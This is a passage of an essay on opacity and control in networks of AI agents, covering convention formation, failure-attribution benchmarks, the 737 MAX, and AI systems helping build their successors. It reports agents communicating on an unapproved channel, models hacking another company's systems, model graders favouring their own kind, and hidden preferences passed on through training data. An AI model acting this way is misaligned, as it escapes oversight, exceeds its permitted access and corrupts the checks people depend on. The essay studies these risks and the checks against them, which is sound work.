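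Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. Once a group had settled on one letter, they introduced committed agents, which always used the other. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (about 2%) could be enough. Groups of 24 Llama 2 agents sometimes needed 16 (67%). Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two letters without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough.

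Trying to steer a group through one insistent agent could change everything in one group and almost nothing in another, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with other models as part of a study of 12 models and 9,115 runs. The formation of conventions was the only finding he rated as robust. At first, all the agents saw the names in the same order, and they seemed to agree without negotiating because they shared a preference among the names. When he gave each agent its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times longer in seven of eight models, and became unreliable in the eighth.

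His result supports the main finding of Ashery and colleagues, who had shuffled the names from the start. It also shows how much can depend on details of a prompt. One model stopped forming conventions when its prompt presented the agent's character as a table instead of a sentence. In a different game, swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. This sensitivity can make an AI system hard to steer, because few users would predict that the order of a list would matter so much.

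Other researchers doubt that the agents' behaviour comes from interaction. According to Bin Tareaf, Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models could be reproducing experiments they had read about in training. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a committed minority could not overturn a convention if the agents were following a script towards a fixed result. But the models could have read about that too, since published experiments on people include minorities that overturned conventions. The reply's stronger argument is that the collective bias differs between models. A memorised experiment might explain why a group agrees, but it would not easily explain why groups of one model favour a particular letter and groups of another do not.

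These experiments mostly used copies of a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in games that mixed models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. Stronger models were harder to sway because they were more likely to repeat whatever the majority of their past games suggested. The person who picks the models for a network may therefore help decide which model's convention prevails, even without sending any messages. The study leaves open whether anyone could measure this influence before the network runs.

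The pattern of communication also affects what groups of language models conclude, as it did in Hutchins's networks. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that discussed political issues and chose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters. When the researchers gave them random or fixed contacts, one side's opinions came to dominate the group. A network's designer can therefore influence the agents' conclusions by deciding which agents can write to which.

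### When programs outrun people

Interacting programs can produce a group effect without any language model. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. That September, the two agencies that regulate US securities and futures markets published a joint report on the crash.

According to the report, a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

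The selling program could not distinguish this rapid trading from demand from new buyers. If trading rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly, its target would rise from 900 to 1,800. Trading volume stopped being a reasonable sign of how much the market could absorb when the programs traded mostly with one another.

The high-speed programs were trading almost 2,000 contracts a second, too fast for anyone to follow and respond. An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. People influenced the outcome by building this pause into the market beforehand. Others have disputed how much one large order contributed to the crash, but the programs would have traded too fast to supervise either way.

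Groups of language models can also exchange more than a supervisor could read. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents in one test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a channel nobody had approved.

### Three kinds of autonomy

"Autonomous", a common label for all these systems, can mean that a system acts without prompting, chooses the means to a goal, or sets the goal itself. The evidence for each differs from case to case.

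Acting without prompting is the least demanding, and a thermostat can do it. The selling program kept placing orders without asking anyone, and the naming-game agents needed only a program to pair them up. Claude's teammates can also move from one task to the next without new instructions from the programmer.

A system can keep running without choosing how to reach its goal. The selling program had almost no choice, because a formula set how much it sold. In the naming game, the agents could choose only a letter. A team of Claude agents has much more freedom, since the lead agent decides how to split up the problem and each agent decides how to investigate its part.

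The lead agent can change who does the work. Anthropic warns that when a user has switched on the team feature, Claude may start teammates without the user requesting or confirming them. The agents in METR's test also communicated in a way that no person had approved. The number of messages alone does not show whether they had adopted a new goal.

None of the other cases clearly shows a system setting its own overall goal. The programmer wanted to find a fault, the investor wanted to sell, and the researchers told the naming-game agents to collect points. But in a team, the lead agent also sets smaller goals for the other agents. An agent checks the network code because another AI model gave it that task. The agents that both investigated the supply chains of 2025 may have followed their instructions as they understood them and still left a gap in the user's report.

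A group can also move reliably towards a result that is nobody's goal. When groups of Llama 3.1 agents drop Q and settle on M, the probabilities of each choice explain the result without assuming that the agents want M. The purchasing manager's agents might similarly keep settling on one of two equally good suppliers. They would have made a choice that the manager left open, perhaps without the manager noticing that there was a choice to make, but they would not have replaced the manager's goal with their own.

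## What designers cannot see in the systems they build

If a group of agents keeps settling on the same one of two equally good suppliers, the people who built the agents may be as unaware of it as the manager. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defines this kind of ignorance in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process relevant to knowing whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

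A program is opaque to a student who hasn't read it yet, but may become clear once they do. A large weather simulation is opaque to everyone because it performs too many operations for a person to check. Checking a billion arithmetic operations at one per second would take almost 32 years, and an ordinary laptop can perform that many in about a second.

Which elements matter depends on the purpose. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. A designer of AI agents wants to know why a report recommends one supplier over another, and has no use for a list of every multiplication inside a model.

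Humphreys wrote that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", because people now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Giere kept people at the centre because he thought only they can know anything. Both claims are about knowledge, but someone may control a process without knowing how it works.

Humphreys also contrasts this opacity with an older kind, in which scientists divide up a project and no one person understands all of it. Designers of AI networks can face both, because they work with trained models whose weights nobody wrote and each designer knows only part of a large design. They also have to deal with how components affect one another.

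### Weights that nobody wrote

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights. Programmers write the training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but if the model favours suppliers with familiar names, no single weight shows this.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the answer, while others calculated that it ended in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its account left out steps the researchers had found. However, they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts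 they tried.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs of failed runs by groups of agents and asked which step caused each failure. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the shorter logs. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each step from the model's internal activity. The probe picked the right step 47.6% of the time, so the model's internal activity contained information that was missing from its answers.

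A probe can find information that the model never uses, because the probe is trained on examples labelled with the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore also intervened in the model, using parts of the network that attended to the failing step to influence the parts that produced the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 30.2% on the shorter logs, but only to 10.7% on the longer ones.

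Researchers can locate some of the information in a model, trace some of its steps, and sometimes change its answers by altering a part they have identified. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer.

### How interactions multiply

Even a designer who fully understood each model would not know from that alone what happens when the models work together. A network of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, so ten components have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. If three components can jointly produce an effect that no two of them produce, there are also 120 groups of three to consider among ten components and 161,700 among a hundred.

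Most of these combinations may not matter. If 99 agents report to one lead and never write to one another, the network has only 99 direct links, although agents that edit the same file can still affect each other. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) looked for the causes of failed runs by checking handoffs, the points where one step uses what an earlier step produced. The number of judgments needed to check every possible handoff grows with the square of the number of steps. They first estimated which steps depended on which, then checked only 13–23% as many handoffs and did at least as well on three sets of logs.

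Errors can also build up along a chain. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and each behaves as the designer predicts 95% of the time. How often the whole chain behaves as predicted depends on how the deviations are related and whether anything corrects them.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten steps go as predicted |
|---|---|
| Deviations are independent and nothing repairs them | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| All ten steps deviate together or none does | 95% |
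| No two steps ever deviate in the same run | 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50% |
| Deviations are independent and a check repairs four in five | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |

Correlated errors make an error-free run more likely, but they also make bad runs worse, because the steps that should catch a mistake tend to fail along with the others. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do the same step and compare answers. If three copies make errors independently, a majority vote raises the accuracy of a step from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of getting ten such steps in a row right from 60% to 93%. If the copies always make the same mistake, voting improves neither figure.

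Agents can lose their independence by talking to one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another task, agents later in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

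A designer can't get the 95% figure by testing the components separately, either, because in the network each one's inputs come from other components. The Llama 3.1 agents that came to prefer the letter M had shown no preference before they played. Humphreys similarly argues that some patterns in simulations of many interacting agents appear only when somebody runs the simulation. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. The result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and somebody would still have to find the turbulence in it.

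### Finding the step that went wrong

Designers of agent networks usually have a log of what every agent wrote and did, but it may not show where a failure began. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent can carry on after a bad decision, and the effects may become visible only many steps later.

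The best-known classification of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The collection later grew to more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of three broad groups, from an edition with over 200 logs:

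- Problems with the specification of the task or the agents' roles made up 41.77%. For example, an agent may ignore an instruction or keep repeating a step.
- Misalignment between agents made up 36.94%, as when one withholds information that another needs or goes ahead without asking about an ambiguity.
- Poor verification made up 21.30%, which includes stopping too early and approving a wrong answer.

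The shares cover the failures in one collection and don't measure how often such systems fail, and newer models may fail differently. But more than a third of the failures occurred between agents, where testing one agent at a time would probably miss them. According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, since capable individuals can also fail in a badly designed organisation.

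A designer who knows the types of failure still has to find out what caused a particular one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the agent and the step responsible. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Most of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled, and their logs had at most ten steps. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some had as many as 130 steps.

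The task was to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Many mistakes are not decisive. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that misses information, which a later agent can still look up. If the agent invents the information instead, later agents may build on the invention.

Three experts labelled the logs by following each agent's reasoning and, where necessary, visiting the websites it had used. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussion. The benchmark's correct answers are therefore expert judgments about what a correction would have done.

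The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best at naming the right step, at 14.2%. When GPT-4o read a whole short log at once, it found the step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, every method came close to zero.

Results have improved a great deal since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter called DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed one. A language model then reads those steps and their immediate context. Combined with an existing method called CORRECT, DuoTrace identified the right agent in 72.3% of all the Who&When failures and the right step in 50.0%, among the highest figures published for the whole benchmark. On the long Magentic-One logs, it found the right step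 in only 31.0%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports higher step accuracy for its method than for ten others, including CORRECT on its own, but does not compare it with DuoTrace.

Some of the difficulty comes from how designers present the logs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the short logs with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together. Its step accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, although the logs contained the same evidence. Grouping raised the newer Claude Opus 5's accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.8%, but it reached 55.2% when the model could explore a map of which steps had influenced which. Bakish and colleagues say that human engineers still mostly have to find the cause of a failure themselves.

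Scores are much higher on failures that researchers cause on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) explains that, for a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know that the error caused the failure. Guo and colleagues found the step that caused the failure in 80.9% of such cases in Magentic-One, but in only 31.0% of the same system's natural failures. Natural failures may contain several mistakes, none of which stands out from an otherwise good run.

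Two further results suggest that interaction makes the task harder. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because existing methods already scored close to the maximum possible on them. In *AgentSoV* (2026), where several faults could affect one another, GPT-5.5 named the exact set of faults in 8.3% of cases, against 9.0% for random guessing. Its first guess was right 67.9% of the time, so it could often find one fault but not the full set.

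A designer can still learn something from many unreliable diagnoses. All three 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they usually named the wrong step in any one log. An engineer could use this to decide which agent to improve first. The methods are much less helpful to the purchasing manager, who has one report and wants to know what is wrong with it.

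### What each group knew about MCAS

A system can be opaque even when people wrote every line of it. According to NPR Illinois' *Welcome To The Entanglement*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis has called the present era the Entanglement because people now make technologies too complex for any of them to understand. His term covers more than designers' reliance on AI. But nobody needs to understand all of an aircraft if someone understands each part and explains it to the people who depend on it.

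MCAS, the software that could push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX, was simple. It read the angle at which air met the wing and, if the angle was too steep, moved the horizontal part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019 it acted on false readings in two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, where it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 they extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. They assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about four seconds, even though a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

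The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated MCAS moving the tail by mistake, but not the faulty sensor that could cause this. A faulty sensor would also set off several alarms, so the tests did not show how a crew would cope with the alarms and the tail movement together.

The regulators knew less. The officials at the Federal Aviation Administration who agreed in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the stronger version. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the documents Boeing had submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. An official who read one of these documents carefully might still not have learned what the finished system could do.

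Airline pilots generally learned that MCAS existed only after the first crash. Boeing then told airlines how to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew of the second aircraft knew which switch to use and, according to Ethiopian investigators, cut the power, but they could not then move the tail by hand while flying very fast.

No trained model was involved, and people at Boeing already knew most of the missing facts. This kind of opacity is easier to fix than the others because people can write down what they know and tell one another. That would not have helped with the untested alarms, because there were no test results to share.

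### Whether an opaque thing can be a tool

One could argue that an opaque system is never a tool. A tool responds dependably, and its user can tell when it has failed. Someone who doesn't know the steps inside a system seems to have no good grounds for believing that it will respond dependably or that they could tell if it failed.

People often use opaque things reliably. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. A shepherd can't say what happens in a dog's brain between hearing the whistle and turning left. In both cases, people know from experience what will follow when they act. None of the five tests for a tool requires the user to know its inner steps, so opacity in Humphreys's sense does not by itself rule anything out as a tool.

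Experience with something is a good substitute for knowing the steps by which it works, as long as it stays the same. Aspirin tablets contain the same compound every year, but a patient who takes aspirin with the blood thinner warfarin is more likely to bleed than one who takes either alone. Five medicines make ten pairs that could interact, and doctors manage this risk partly by changing one medicine at a time.

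A network of AI agents can change much more often. A company may replace a model, an engineer may reword a prompt, or another firm may alter an agent that supplies some of the data. Small changes can have large effects, as Bin Tareaf found when he reordered two actions listed in a prompt. Successful runs from before such a change are evidence about a somewhat different system.

Designers can retest a system after each change, but this takes many runs. If 300 independent test runs all succeed, a designer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If a network has 100 components and each changes once a month, something changes about three times a day, and repeating the tests after every change would take about 1,000 runs a day.

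Designers can avoid some of this by keeping the same versions of models and prompts for months and by limiting which agents can write to which. A network kept stable in this way may become as dependable as a medicine, even though nobody understands its inner steps any better. The case against calling a network a tool is therefore strongest when its parts keep changing, especially if different companies control them.

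A person can still steer a model whose weights no one can interpret if tests show how it responds. When knowledge of a system is divided among people, its operators may not know where to intervene, as happened with the 737 MAX pilots, but someone who does know can tell them.

Opacity that comes from interactions harms manipulability most, because an instruction's effect then depends on parts that the person may not know about and that may have changed since the last test. The manager can work with a search agent whose weights nobody understands. Working with a network is much harder if the instruction "certified suppliers only" removes uncertified firms on Friday but only moves them down the list on Monday, because somebody updated another agent over the weekend.

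## Designers who depend on the AI they design

The engineer who updated that agent over the weekend may have asked one AI model to write the change and another to test it. If so, the engineer relies partly on models much like those in the network to understand the change. This difficulty is called entanglement.

Most people picture a designer as separate from the thing they design. For example, an instrument maker marks degrees on the rim of a hoey without using the hoey to decide where the marks should go. The maker then compares the marks with those on a more precise instrument and throws the hoey away if its marks are wrong.

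### Designers inside their own designs

In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, Danny Hillis calls the present era the Entanglement. He argues that people learned to control nature by discovering its laws, then built computers and institutions too complex to control in the same way. He says people now bargain with these creations and coax them in roughly the right direction.

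Hillis's most concrete example is design by simulated evolution. A program generates many designs, alters them at random, keeps the ones that work best, and repeats this over many generations. People may adjust the settings or choose designs they find attractive, which he calls "input without control". On the Connection Machine, an early parallel computer, simulated walking machines evolved to exploit a tiny rounding error in the arithmetic hardware that the programmers had not known about.

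Still, somebody must have worked out later what the walking machines were doing, or Hillis could not have described it. Running the same designs on a computer with different arithmetic would probably have revealed it, because the machines would have walked differently.

Joi Ito's *Designing our Complex Future with Machines* starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. Early cybernetics treated scientists and engineers as outside the systems they controlled. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, prefers a later version in which the observer is part of the system, as a driver in a traffic jam is part of the traffic. MIT's *New Intersections for Design, Science, and Publishing* quotes an earlier essay in which he says designers are "no longer the central planner, but rather participants within the systems".

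Ito wants designers to choose humility over control, but he doesn't think they are powerless. He follows the systems researcher Donella Meadows, who thought that changing a system's goals had more effect than adjusting its settings. Designers can study a system they are part of and try to change it, just as a driver in traffic can also count cars from a bridge or campaign for a toll.

In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, Lucy Suchman (2000) doubts that designers ever had the control that Hillis thinks they are losing. Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at a multinational company, criticises what she calls "design from nowhere", in which anonymous designers deliver finished products to users they have never met. In practice, other people have to install, adapt and maintain a system before it is useful. She concludes that designers' control is illusory, and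 that they should see themselves as joining a network of people who already have work to do.

In her view, designers are still personally responsible for what they build, because everyone sees a system from a particular, partial perspective. Since nobody can see the whole system, she proposes bringing together people who know different things about it.

### A weak claim and a strong one

These writers could be read as making either of two claims. The weak claim is that designers' tools influence them. This is true of nearly everyone. Even a plotter thinks about the sea in terms of charts, and Hutchins would add that culture supplies most of what anyone thinks with.

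The strong claim is that designers can no longer check the system for errors from outside it. If that were true, they could not tell whether a change had worked, because their only evidence would come from the system they had changed. They might still affect what it did, but they could not steer it towards the results they wanted.

None of the three defends the strong claim in this form, and Hillis and Suchman both insist on human responsibility, which suggests they think people can still act. AI researchers disagree along similar lines. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, says some observers expect automated AI research to make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

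### How an error could pass from one model to the next

Suppose an AI model slightly favours suppliers with familiar names, nobody has noticed, and its makers use it to help build its successor.

The model writes some of the code that trains and tests its successor. A person can read this code and run it on examples with known answers. But suppose the model writes a test of purchasing advice that includes only well-known firms. A successor that wrongly rejects obscure firms would pass, even though the test's code contains no bug.

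The model also produces training data, such as thousands of sample purchasing reports. A person can read some of them and filter out those with wrong prices. Each report may look sensible even if the model recommends familiar firms too often, since a familiar firm is often a good choice. To detect this bias, someone would have to count which firms win across the whole collection.

Some patterns may be invisible even to a careful reader. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned owls. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different starting weights. A company that trains its next model from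 fresh weights may therefore avoid this effect, but the model could still learn the preference from the sample reports' recommendations.

Next, the older model grades the successor's answers, and training adjusts the successor to earn higher grades. People can grade a sample themselves and compare their grades with the model's. But with 400 answers, they can estimate a percentage only to within about five points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049), so they could easily miss a bias that changes three recommendations in every hundred.

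Finally, the model proposes experiments, and a person chooses among them. Because the test scores look good, the model may never propose testing obscure suppliers. The person then makes a reasonable choice from a list that lacks the most useful experiment, and can be manipulated through what the list contains.

The error may fade or grow over several generations. Let b be the percentage of reports that recommend a familiar firm for no good reason. Each round of training multiplies b by r, and checks then remove a share k of what remains:

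next b = r(1 − k)b

Suppose b starts at 5% and r is 1.1. Without checks, b reaches 5 × 1.1⁵, or about 8.1%, after five generations. If checks remove a fifth of the error each generation, b falls to 5 × 0.88⁵, or about 2.6%. Here, even a fairly poor check is enough to shrink the error, as long as it can detect it. If the checker has the same preference for familiar firms, k may be zero.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, raises the possibility that r is above 1 for more serious faults. It warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour their makers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. It gives no measurement that could be used to estimate r.

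### What the companies report

Outsiders can see little of this loop, so most of the figures come from the companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is a share of lines, and it counts only lines the company can trace to Claude. It doesn't show who made the important decisions, since ten lines that determine how to grade answers may matter more than a thousand that draw a chart.

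Claude also reviews proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. The company describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed. This is good evidence that Claude can find human errors, but much weaker evidence that it would find errors in code written by another copy of Claude.

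In one research project, Claude agents designed all the experiments themselves. The problem was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how far the stronger model's score rose from a floor, the weak supervisor's own score, towards a ceiling, the strong model's score after training on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

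Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

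An Anthropic employee who relies on AI this way says that everything seems automated on good days, but when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

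Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so even its measure of how much it relies on Claude depends on Claude. Its monitoring also relies on automated systems. According to Mint, one system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. The staff's knowledge of the other records depends on how well the automated systems sort them.

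OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI said in early September it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic says that people are still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. People have a good deal of control because they set priorities, but they do so partly in response to results that models have produced and summarised.

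A more recent estimate comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though this figure was very uncertain. It also found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Individuals can speed up more than the company as a whole, but the gap between these estimates is also a reason not to rely on staff impressions alone.

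### Whether models favour their own kind

If models overrate models like themselves, ratings such as Anthropic's could be too generous, and errors could survive the grading step in the loop.

One of Anthropic's own tests shows how hard this is to rule out. The company found 129 moments in research sessions when a person had taken an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, then chose between the model's proposal and the person's. It chose the proposals of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of the newer Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

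Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't favour Claude regardless of quality, but it could still give Claude a smaller advantage in both sets, enough to decide close cases. A more direct test would add proposals from another company's models and have people judge some of the pairs without knowing who wrote them.

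Other researchers have found such an advantage. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores of nine AI judges with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. After allowing for the answers' quality, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models in their respective families.

A model may also be right to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Much of the capable models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer to a correct one. Having the model reason at length before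 judging reduced this harmful preference.

Stronger models made such mistakes less often, so the average grade may improve from one generation to the next. The remaining errors are the ones the models are worst at judging, and those are the most likely to survive in a development loop. These studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### The compiler that compiles itself

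Programmers have worked with a similar loop for decades. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an earlier version of the compiler to translate the new one.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler used to build other compilers could hide an attack. An attacker alters the compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it translates a login program. The altered compiler also recognises the source code of a compiler and adds both alterations to the translated version. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the altered one will contain the alterations.

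This looks like good support for the strong claim, since the programmers have only the corrupted compiler to make a clean one with. But David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, described a solution in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler that other people wrote independently.

Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T the independent compiler. Write C(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from s. If A is what its makers say it is, it will reproduce itself when it translates its own source, so A = C(s, A). Wheeler's check has two translations and a comparison:

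B = C(s, T)

A′ = C(s, B)

Does A′ = A?

B and A will contain different instructions, because T translates in its own way. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave alike and produce identical output when each translates s. A′ should therefore match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden alteration that T lacks, A′ and A will differ. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that contained an attack of this kind.

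T can be slow and have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the trick hidden in A. The programmers still rely on a compiler, but its history differs from A's in the way that matters, so the strong claim is false for compilers.

### What could check a model independently

Wheeler's method does not transfer directly to AI models. It works because the source code specifies what the compiler should do and a faithful translation has one exact result. A model's training code and data don't specify whether it should prefer familiar suppliers. Repeating the training with small differences would produce different weights even if nothing had gone wrong, so there is no exact copy to compare with the original.

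Some tasks can be checked without relying on a model's opinion. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make a small training program run faster while the program still passes correctness tests that people fixed in advance. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The result depends on the measured time and those tests, so a judge's preference for Claude can't affect it. Anthropic also had a model classify programming sessions by type, and compared the labels with records that software made automatically during the sessions, such as whether a session had added any lines of code.

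Clocks and records can't show whether a purchasing report gives good advice, so the obvious substitute for T is a model from another company. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 10% of reports. If the second misses a tenth of these mistakes, 1% of reports still contain one after checking. If it misses half of them because it learned from similar data, 5% do.

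In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

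A rival company's model can therefore help catch faults peculiar to Claude, such as those caused by an error in one company's training data. It is a poor check on a preference for familiar suppliers, because well-known firms appear more often in almost any large collection of web text.

A designer can test for that preference with a simple procedure that needs no second model. The designer gives the model two offers and records its choice, then swaps the suppliers' names, keeps the prices and delivery dates the same, and asks again. If the recommendation follows the name over many pairs, the name is affecting the choice. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and a designer who uses AI for everything else can still carry it out. The strong claim is therefore too strong for AI models as well.

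But the swap can reveal only a bias that somebody already suspects, whereas Wheeler's comparison reveals any difference between the two compilers, even one caused by an attack nobody has imagined. The owner of a small firm that keeps losing orders might suspect the preference long before an engineer does, which is a practical reason to follow Suchman's advice and involve people who know the system from other positions.

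People outside the company can also question how it interprets its evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also objected that the report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

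The public does not see all the evidence that evaluators see. Diario Popular reports that before METR published its later study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgment more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

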